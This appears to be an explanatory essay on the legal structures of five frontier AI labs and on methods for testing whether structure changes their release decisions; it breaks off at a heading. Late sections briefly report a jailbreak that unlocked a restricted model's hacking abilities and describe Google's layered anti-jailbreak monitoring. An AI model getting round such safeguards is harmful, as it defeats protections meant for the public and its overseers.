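# Comparing AI labs with different legal forms: does structure change conduct?

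## Who legally controls each frontier AI developer?

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Most comparisons cover five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They sell similar products and hire from the same small pool of researchers, but they differ in legal form. Legal form here means the type of entity a lab is, who elects its directors, and to whom those directors owe duties. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta and xAI are controlled by their founders.

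OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately chose unusual legal forms. Directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, who mostly want returns. The founders of both labs argued that advanced AI could harm many people who are neither shareholders nor customers, and that somebody other than investors should therefore have power over the board. Supporters and critics still disagree about whether such arrangements affect when a lab releases a model, what it publishes about the risks, and which laws it lobbies for.

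Control of a company consists of several rights: electing the directors, being owed duties by them, claiming the profits, and changing the company's governing rules. In a small family firm, the same few people hold all of these rights. The AI labs divide them among different parties to different degrees. The right to change the rules deserves as much attention as the others because whoever holds it may be able to take back the rest.

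| Lab | Who elects the directors | To whom directors owe duties | Who has a claim on profits | Who can change the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | Shareholders, people the company affects and its public mission; on safety questions, the mission alone | Shareholders, including the Foundation (about 26% in October 2025) and Microsoft (about 27%) | The board and shareholders, within undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California |
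| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the rest | Stockholders, people the company affects and its public mission | Holders of Class A and Class N shares | The board and stockholders; under the terms described in 2023, a stockholder supermajority could amend the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect the board of the parent | Alphabet and its shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's board and shareholders, with two founders holding about half the votes |
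| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding about 61% of the votes | Meta and its shareholders | Meta's shareholders | Meta's board and shareholders, so in practice Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Shareholders of its parent, SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the dominant vote | SpaceX and its shareholders | SpaceX's shareholders | SpaceX's board and shareholders, with Musk dominant |

### OpenAI

OpenAI has had its present structure since October 2025, when it replaced its capped-profit arm, which limited investors' returns, with OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.

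The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. After the October 2025 restructuring, it also held about 26% of the equity, plus a warrant that would give it more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Each new funding round dilutes these stakes, but it doesn't reduce the Foundation's power over the board, which comes from a special right rather than the size of its holding.

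The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and nobody outside can vote them out. However, the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and they negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. In October 2025 nearly every Foundation director also sat on the company's board, which makes it harder to imagine the Foundation's board disciplining the company's board.

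The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the main exception to that overlap. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. Under the terms that the Delaware attorney general announced, the committee can require safeguards for a model, including a halt to its release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The terms also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This duty is stronger than the one in public benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance the mission with shareholders' interests.

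### Anthropic: a trust and a founders' company

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October before selling shares to the public, states that its purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must weigh that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects.

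Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form permits directors to give weight to the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to do it. Under that form alone, investors elect the directors, so a director who ignores everyone else risks little. Anthropic created the trust to address this problem. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and remove some of its directors.

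*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who advised Anthropic and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a design in which the trustees would start with one of five board seats, then get two and eventually three as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones. They would also receive advance notice of some important board actions. Most trusts have named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them, but this one is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which exists to pursue a purpose and has no such beneficiaries. The design instead gave the right to enforce the trust in court to the parties it is supposed to check, namely the company and groups of stockholders with a large enough holding over a long enough time.

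The registration statement keeps the trust and adds a second centre of power next to it. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the authorised board; otherwise generally none | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
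| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One vote per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class F consists of a single share. Its votes do not depend on how much of the company the founders own, so they can sell stock for years without losing their majority. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, based on the amended prospectus, reports that each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. The members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can therefore control the share's vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who joined in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is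 not a member and has no part in the 50.1%.

According to prospectus figures published by Financial Express, each of the seven founders keeps about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering. Four founders, with less than 13% of that stock between them, could outvote every other holder on a general matter, but no single founder could. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Musk alone.

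Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning a listed firm in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a firm may opt out of some requirements, including the one that a majority of directors be independent. The label fits Anthropic a little oddly, because the group with more than half of the general votes does not elect most of the board.

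### Can the founders overrule the trust?

Class F holders cannot choose the majority of Anthropic's board in a routine election, because the registration statement gives the Class F share 50.1% of the vote only for directors "other than the Class T directors", who are the majority. The trust does not run the company either. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Years earlier, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted a company spokesperson as saying that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. But boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, so trustees who wanted a new one could elect directors who agreed with them and leave the decision to the board. That route is slower and more visible than direct dismissal, and it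 depends on directors who owe their duties to the company, not to the trust.

The 2023 design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe against the trustees' actions, but *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. How much this threatened the trust depended on the size of the supermajority, which the descriptions quoted in the essay don't specify. The trust would have very little power if two or three large investors could form the supermajority, but it would be fairly secure if nearly every stockholder had to agree. Outsiders had to go to some trouble to find out the required fraction. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*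 draws on earlier charters obtained from the state of Delaware.

Anthropic's listing has changed the question of who controls the company, because the founders now have a block of votes that did not exist in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company through the Class F share, that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, says in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that a board committee controlled by the founders can help to overrule one of the trust's four appointments. In his view, this weakens the trust but does not fundamentally change the company's governance.

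Fried and Mowshowitz describe different mechanisms, and both could be right. Fried is talking about a single seat, while Mowshowitz is talking about the trust as a whole. Even a single seat could matter a great deal in a close vote. If the board has seven members and the trust appoints four, losing one appointment would leave the trust with three seats against four.

The cover page of the registration statement partly supports his version but does not prove it. It says that the trust "generally" has authority over the Class T seats, which implies exceptions, and it describes a class of employee stock that votes only on "certain limited matters". The trust's powers would be an obvious candidate for such a vote, and if they are included, the founders cannot act without the employees' agreement. The cover refers investors to the description of capital stock for details, and the fractions given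 there determine whether his version is correct.

How close the founders could come to amending the trust depends on the majority required and on whether the Class F share counts. Their Class A shares give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote, or roughly 11% for the seven. If they all voted the same way and the Class F share counted, they would start with about 61%. That would leave them less than six points short of a two-thirds requirement, but to reach 85% they would need more than half of the votes held by everybody else. If the Class F share did not count, the seven would have only a little over a fifth of the Class A stock. The statement that founders and employees can overrule the trust is therefore best treated as Mowshowitz's interpretation, since the size of the necessary vote is still unknown. There is firmer support for the finding that the trust elects the majority of the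 board and that it keeps this power only conditionally.

### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*, drawing on a Financial Times analysis, puts the total at around $120 billion, including a further sale of shares by the underwriters and a private placement. The price fell below $83 within days.

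At Anthropic, unlike at many companies, a falling share price would not allow unhappy shareholders to vote out directors or a buyer to acquire enough stock to replace them. Public investors cannot win a general vote against the Class F share, and even a majority of the general votes would not give them control of the Class T seats. The company also has no early need to please the market, because it has cash reserves of around $250 billion after the sale, according to Mint. The prospectus warns buyers that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests over any time span.

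Investors still have some influence. A company that plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing may need to raise more money from them, and employees who are paid largely in stock will care about its price. These pressures affect the founders and staff, who hold the votes, but perhaps affect the trustees much less, because they hold no stock.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The other three labs have more familiar structures. Each is part of a larger company with supervoting stock, which gives its holders a larger share of the votes than their economic stake in the company.

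Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders, and Alphabet's management and board have the final say over its models. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, its Class A shares one, and its Class C shares none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B stock. Together they hold slightly more than half of the votes, according to Alphabet's filings for 2024 and 2025, but they have a majority only when they agree. They could also lose that majority, because Class B shares generally convert to Class A shares when a founder sells them or gives them away, and both men have reduced their holdings over the years.

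Zuckerberg has firmer control of Meta. He too holds shares with ten votes each, and according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement (the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting), he owns roughly an eighth of the equity but holds about 61% of the votes. He can elect the whole board and defeat any shareholder proposal alone.

xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, before SpaceX sold shares to the public, and so it no longer has shareholders of its own to elect a board. Musk is the chief executive of SpaceX and its dominant voter. Of the five labs this is the one where ownership, votes and daily management lie most nearly in the same hands.

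Outside the United States and Alphabet's orbit, four more developers appear in some comparisons:

- **Mistral** is a private French company in which the three founders share ownership with investors, among them the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which bought about 11% in 2025.
- **DeepSeek** is a private Chinese company under the control of Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer.
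- **Alibaba**, the listed Chinese group that develops the Qwen models, lets a partnership of its senior managers nominate a simple majority of the directors, on whom the shareholders then vote.
- **Z.ai**, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and has had a stock market listing in Hong Kong since January 2026.

### Four categories that overlap

Commentators usually sort the labs into four kinds: nonprofit-controlled (OpenAI), trust-governed (Anthropic), big-tech-owned (Google DeepMind) and founder-controlled (Meta and xAI). These labels describe different things, so a lab can easily fit more than one. "Trust-governed" refers to who elects the board, "big-tech-owned" to who owns the equity, and "founder-controlled" to who has the votes.

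A trust governs Anthropic, and since the company's listing its founders have also controlled it. Google DeepMind belongs to a large technology company in which two founders appear to hold a majority of the votes. Meta is a large technology company controlled by its founder. Large technology companies also back OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs not usually described as owned by big tech. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, where Class N stock gives strategic partners a share of the profits and almost no votes.

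With only five labs, moving one from one category to another can reverse a result. Suppose someone finds that founder-controlled labs publish less about their models than the rest do. The usual classification compares Meta and xAI with Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI. If founder control instead means that founders hold most of the general votes, Anthropic joins the first group, and Alphabet probably does too. If both move, OpenAI is the only lab left in the second group, and the comparison can't separate the effect of founder control from anything else that makes OpenAI different.

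A steadier way to divide the labs is by whether a nonprofit or trust with a public mission can elect most of the directors. One can at OpenAI and Anthropic, the mission-controlled labs, but not at the other three. This division is also the one that bears on the founders' original argument for unusual legal forms, though it groups together two rather different arrangements. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board, and one of its committees can stop a release. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, while the company's founders hold a majority of the other votes.

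Anyone linking a decision to a legal form also has to use the rules in force on the day of the decision, which for three of the five labs are not the rules in the table above. When Anthropic released a model in late 2023, the trust could fill one board seat in five, and the Class F share did not exist until November 2026. Nearly everything on record about Anthropic's conduct therefore predates its present structure. Much of OpenAI's record likewise predates October 2025, and xAI released its earliest models when it had its own board.

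## What would show that legal form changes conduct?

Legal form changes a lab's conduct if the same lab, with the same people and money, would have acted differently under another form. Suppose Anthropic holds back a model for three months while Meta releases a comparable one immediately. The trust may have caused the delay, but Anthropic's founders might have waited even if they had been running an ordinary company, and nobody can observe what they would have done in that case.

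In *Beyond Mill*, an essay on research methods in political science, Seawright writes a causal effect as Y(T) − Y(C). Y(T) is the outcome when a case has the feature of interest (the "treatment"), and Y(C) is the outcome when the same case lacks it (the "control"). For Anthropic, Y(T) could be the number of weeks between the end of a model's testing and its release with the trust in place, and Y(C) the number without it. A researcher can observe only one of these numbers and has to estimate the other.

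The estimate of the trust's effect depends on which alternative the researcher assumes. Without the trust, investors might elect most of Anthropic's board, or the founders might. Comparing the real Anthropic with an investor-run version measures the effect of keeping investors from controlling the board, while comparing it with a founder-run version measures the effect of limiting the founders' power.

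Holding people and money fixed also needs care, because legal form can affect both. Gad Weiss of New York University, writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), argues that unusual structures can make it harder to raise capital and, where they cap employees' gains, to hire. If a lab had less money because of its form and released models late as a result, the form would in a sense have caused the delay, but the board would not have restrained anybody. The narrower question is whether the people with formal power used it, or whether managers acted differently because those people might use it.

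### Four routes from form to conduct

Legal form would affect conduct most directly through the choice of directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that investors in a typical start-up take board seats and preferred stock, and that they influence budgets, strategy, and the hiring and firing of senior managers through the board. Investors lack this power at mission-controlled labs. If that matters, those labs should sometimes accept setbacks that rivals with comparable models refuse, such as a delayed release or a lost contract. The prediction fails if they accept such setbacks about as rarely as their rivals do.

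The test has to involve a promise that is expensive to keep, since any lab can keep one that costs nothing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come if public benefit becomes expensive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as accepting evaluators inside the company but refusing to slow development unless the whole industry does. If Anthropic acts accordingly, that will count against the prediction in a case that requires a very large sacrifice, though perhaps not in cases that require smaller ones. Weiss argues that the prediction could also fail because independent directors with the right motives may still miss a danger, since they know less about the product than the founders do.

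Legal form could also change conduct through the law on what directors may put ahead of profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said Musk's offer was so far above the company's estimated worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have given weight to the public interest.

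Weiss doubts that these duties make much difference in ordinary business. Courts usually defer to directors' commercial decisions, and directors of a conventional company can defend spending on safety as good for long-term profits. The prediction is therefore only that public benefit corporations will differ from other labs mainly when somebody offers to buy the company, or when a sacrifice has no plausible business justification. If Alphabet or Meta makes similar sacrifices and no shareholder successfully sues, fear of the law probably wasn't what held conventional companies back. Because the law permits such sacrifices but does not require them, two public benefit corporations could behave very differently without refuting the prediction.

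Legal form could also change conduct by limiting what investors can demand. A lab whose investors cannot replace the board should be better able to keep costly commitments when it needs money. If such labs dropped their commitments before funding rounds as readily as labs with powerful investors, that would be evidence against this effect. If legal form does work this way, Meta should resemble Anthropic, since Mark Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other investors and they cannot replace the board either.

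But formal protection may not be enough. Weiss points out that investors, founders and large technology companies have informal power because they supply the money, talent and computing that a lab needs. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fan and Nguyen. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but he returned within days.

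One could expect the profit cap that OpenAI used until 2025 to make investors less focused on profit and so more tolerant of caution. Weiss argues that a cap could do the reverse, because investors who gain little from a rise in the company's long-term value have less reason to support safety measures that cost money now. Someone could use these two arguments to explain almost any behaviour after the fact, so a researcher should commit to a prediction before looking at the evidence.

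The remaining route is compulsory disclosure. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks to its business. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus ran to 318 pages, with nearly 100 on risk factors, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The risks include AI systems acting autonomously with unintended results, and the company cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If this route works, a lab should disclose more when it lists its shares, regardless of who elects its directors, and the new material should mostly concern things that investors care about. The route fails if the filings only repeat what the lab had already published. Labs inside large listed groups are a harder case, because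 a problem with one model may be too small to matter to the parent's shareholders.

### Comparing labs with each other

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways of finding a cause by comparing cases. His method of agreement looks for the one circumstance that cases with the same outcome share. MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates it with four students who go to the nurse's office after eating different lunches. Coleslaw is the only food that all four ate, so it is the suspected cause.

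Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish something that other labs keep private. Both labs have mission control, but they also share a history, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Even if mission control were the only thing they had in common, that would not show that it led them to publish. One lab might publish because of its board and the other because a regulator asked. Mill's *A System of Logic* gives the example of two extremely generous people who may share one feature of their upbringing and yet owe their generosity to other things.

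Mill's method of difference avoids this problem by comparing two cases that are alike in everything except the suspected cause, but he did not think it could work for societies. Mill argues in *A System of Logic* that two nations alike in everything else would also have the same trade policy, because laws are themselves the effects of earlier causes. Labs' legal forms have earlier causes too. Anthropic's founders created the trust because of their beliefs about AI, and those beliefs would probably have affected the company's releases anyway. Researchers call such a factor a confounder because it influences both form and conduct, and so can make form look like a cause when it is not.

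Comparing Anthropic with Meta means using Meta's conduct to estimate how Anthropic would have behaved under Meta's legal form. This works only if the two labs would have behaved identically under the same form. Seawright considers David Koch and John Menard, two conservative American billionaires, and asks whether Menard is quieter about politics because his fortune depends on shops that bear his name. But the men also differ in family background, home, charities and friends. Seawright concludes that even identical twins would differ in ways that might matter, and labs are surely harder to match.

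Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists the assumptions a researcher must make to use Mill's methods on a few cases: the cause always has its effect, the measurements contain no errors, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact. The last assumption looks especially doubtful for labs. A board's veto might matter a great deal under a chief executive who wants to release models quickly and hardly at all under a cautious one.

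Comparison can still show that labs behave differently, and it can refute sweeping claims. One such claim is that only mission-controlled labs publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A single founder-controlled lab with a published framework disproves this claim, but it does not show that mission control contributed nothing at the labs that have it. Mill himself draws this distinction.

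### Comparing a lab with itself

A before-and-after comparison studies the same lab before and after its legal form changes. Many of the founders, staff and habits stay in place, which brings the comparison closer to Mill's method of difference. But other conditions also change from one year to the next, as the lab's models improve, competitors catch up and governments pass laws.

Research on therapies for individual patients offers a partial remedy. *Single case designs* describes studies that track one skill the treatment targets and another it does not. If the treatment works, only the targeted skill should improve. Similarly, OpenAI's directors acquired a safety duty in the October 2025 restructuring, but that duty does not cover subscription prices. If only safety decisions changed, that would point towards the restructuring, while if everything changed at once, that would suggest a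 new strategy or a new market. Following other labs over the same months also helps, because an industry-wide trend should affect them too.

A stronger check is to withdraw the treatment and see whether behaviour returns to its earlier level, as *The Case Study and Single Case Design* explains. Labs seldom go back to an old structure, so researchers will rarely be able to do this. Timing is also a problem, because managers know about a restructuring long before it takes effect and may change the lab's conduct early.

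A future change described in Anthropic's filing shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of legal form. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting stock is gone. If Anthropic's conduct then changes, the new rules and the founders' departure will both be plausible causes.

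### Tracing a single decision

Process tracing means reconstructing one decision from documents and testimony to find out what caused it. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a narrative or a timeline and then looking for evidence that would distinguish between the possible explanations. He sorts this evidence into four tests, building on the work of the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The examples below concern the hypothesis that a lab postponed a model because of its board.

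| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | A director spoke publicly about the model's dangers a month earlier |
| Hoop | Still possible, but not confirmed | Eliminated | The board knew about the planned release before the lab postponed it |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | Minutes record that managers asked to release the model and the directors refused |
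| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A complete record of required approvals has one refusal, and it is the board's |

Hoop tests can be useful even when a lab keeps its minutes secret. For example, the claim that the trust's majority on Anthropic's board delayed a model in late 2023 fails because the trust had no majority then.

Doubly decisive tests are rare in social science, so investigators usually combine weaker ones. Collier uses the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which hoop tests clear two suspects in a racehorse trainer's death and several smaller clues then point to the horse. If a lab postpones a model, explanations other than legal form might be a technical fault, a shortage of computing power or the managers' own caution. Unlike the suspects in the story, these explanations can be true together. For example, a technical fault might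 be what persuaded a worried board to act. Collier's 2019 addendum cites later work on rival explanations that do not exclude one another.

The strength of evidence also depends on what else the researcher knows. Minutes showing that a board refused a release are strong evidence that it changed the outcome if the managers wanted to release the model. The same minutes prove very little if the managers had already decided to wait and wanted the board to share the responsibility. A board can also have influence without voting, because managers may drop a plan that they expect it to reject, so the absence of a recorded refusal doesn't rule out the board's influence.

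Process tracing can give good evidence that a board changed a particular decision, which comparisons between labs cannot do. It gives much weaker evidence of how often boards change decisions, because the best documents tend to come out through lawsuits and public crises, and decisions that end up in court may not be typical.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The calculation requires a starting probability for the hypothesis, and how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. All the numbers below are invented.

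Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% belief that the board mattered to a decision, and then finds minutes showing that it overruled management. She thinks the chance of finding such minutes is 0.4 if the board mattered and 0.02 if it did not. Her new belief is:

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.12 ÷ 0.134, or about 90%.

Now suppose that she finds only a published safety framework. Most labs might publish one whatever their boards do, so she sets the probabilities at 0.9 if the board mattered and 0.8 if it did not:

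(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83, or about 33%.

The minutes are 20 times as likely if the board mattered as if it didn't, while the framework is only 1.125 times as likely. It would take 26 independent pieces of evidence as weak as the framework to outweigh the minutes. A lab's public statements are hardly independent of one another, since the same few people often write or approve them.

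If the researcher could read all the minutes and found no such refusal, her belief would fall from 30% to about 21%. She would learn almost nothing from not having the minutes if the lab never let her see them.

The 90% result depends heavily on the figure of 0.02. Suppose managers often ask boards to take the blame for delays the managers themselves want, so that the minutes would have a 0.2 chance of turning up even if the board had not mattered. The same document would then raise her belief only to about 46%.

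## Have some kinds of lab released models more cautiously?

A lab that is worried about a model can delay its release, offer it only to selected customers, disable some of its functions, or keep its weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the lab's help. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a lab gains commercially from every extra week the best model is on the market, but that extra weeks of testing make it more confident that a launch is safe.

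How strongly a delay suggests caution depends on how much it costs the lab, which depends on what rivals are selling. If a rival already offers a comparable model, customers can leave, and the delay protects the public less because a model with similar dangers is already available. If no rival does, the lab gives up some of the profit from its lead but can probably earn much of it later.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

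OpenAI made the first famous decision to hold back a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. It said that people could use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it gave up little by delaying, and critics suspected that the warning was partly publicity. No company had released an equivalent model, but two recent Brown University graduates published a copy about the size of the full model in August.

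Google held its chatbots back for much longer. Its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but the public got only a limited trial of LaMDA, from August 2022. Executives worried about false and offensive answers and the damage these could do to a company that people rely on for search results. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertising.

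Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company later said it had been wary of speeding up the field by demonstrating new capabilities, and that it released Claude in March 2023 because the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit board, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and took a lead in the consumer market that Google or Anthropic might have had if they had not delayed their own releases. In hindsight, these were probably the two most expensive voluntary delays, and neither lab was mission-controlled at the time. Google belonged to Alphabet, and Anthropic did not decide to set up its trust until 2023, according to TIME.

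### Who publishes the weights?

Meta chose a far more open policy. It offered the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked online within about a week. From Llama 2 (July 2023) to Llama 4 (April 2025), Meta let almost anyone download its models and use them commercially. xAI has also published weights, including those of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025.

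Releasing a model's weights is hard to reverse. A lab can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs only on its own servers, or withdraw it. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the lab cannot recall those copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards with further training. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two mission-controlled labs, have kept the weights of their best models private, which is the clearest lasting difference between them and the two founder-controlled labs.

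Business strategy explains much of the difference in which labs publish model weights, though. Meta earns its money from advertising and doesn't depend on selling access to models, so it loses less revenue by giving them away, and doing so hurts competitors that do depend on those sales. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published weights, and their ownership arrangements differ from Meta's and from each other's. Google keeps its main Gemini models closed but publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had postponed them in July for more safety tests because, Altman said, weights can't be taken back once they are out.

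Meta then changed its policy. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, without publishing the weights, though in August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta may have made its early openness possible, but he controlled the company the whole time, so his control cannot explain why it later withheld the weights of its leading model.

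### Mythos, Astra and Argon

In 2026, several labs had models that could find and exploit software flaws much faster than people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades labs on their safety practices, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attack code without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

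Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the company first limited the model to a group of key partners so that they could secure important software. The restriction lasted from the spring until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra guardrails for public use. The company gave up wider sales in the meantime, but no rival seems to have had an equally capable system that customers could buy instead. A limited release can also suit a lab that is short of computing power, and it advertises how powerful the model is. Anthropic could have had these motives as well as real concern about cyberattacks.

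When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it restricted what the model would do more than who could use it. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Most buyers want the model for other work, so the restriction probably cost OpenAI little revenue.

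Google followed on 30 September with Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be available soon. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that the first users were selected cybersecurity partners. Google vetted these partners through its Fairwind programme, allowed only approved teams to use the model, and forbade them to share or resell access.

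Google opened Argon to subscribers and developers on 13 October. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google had by then added several things, including three layers of protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. One layer examines the request and the conversation around it, another looks for dangerous inputs that seem harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. OpenAI already had a comparable model on sale, so Google risked losing some customers during the restricted period, but that period lasted only 13 days.

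All three releases gave defenders a head start or kept the most dangerous functions from the public. Google did this without a nonprofit or trust overseeing it, so it is hard to credit that kind of oversight with the practice. Anthropic's restriction lasted for months and Google's for less than two weeks, but the comparison isn't quite fair to Google, because it released its model after others had already spent months testing safeguards.

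### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's most abrupt withdrawal of a model was a response to a government order. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. According to Gold, the order barred foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

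The government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, an Anthropic investor. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some approved American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. Access began to return the next day.

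NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as commercially costly and mentions critics who thought it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Neither Anthropic nor the government explained what technical changes had ended the shutdown.

This suspension should not count as evidence that Anthropic is cautious, because the company had no practical choice about complying, regardless of who elected its directors. If anything, it is slight evidence of the opposite, since Anthropic had judged the model safe enough to release and disagreed with the government about how serious the flaw was.

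OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. In late June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A request is easier to refuse than an order, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's two best models off the market. It complied but objected publicly. Altman wrote that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reports. OpenAI would apparently have released the model more widely on its own, so this restriction also counts as the government's decision.

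### The pauses of July to September 2026

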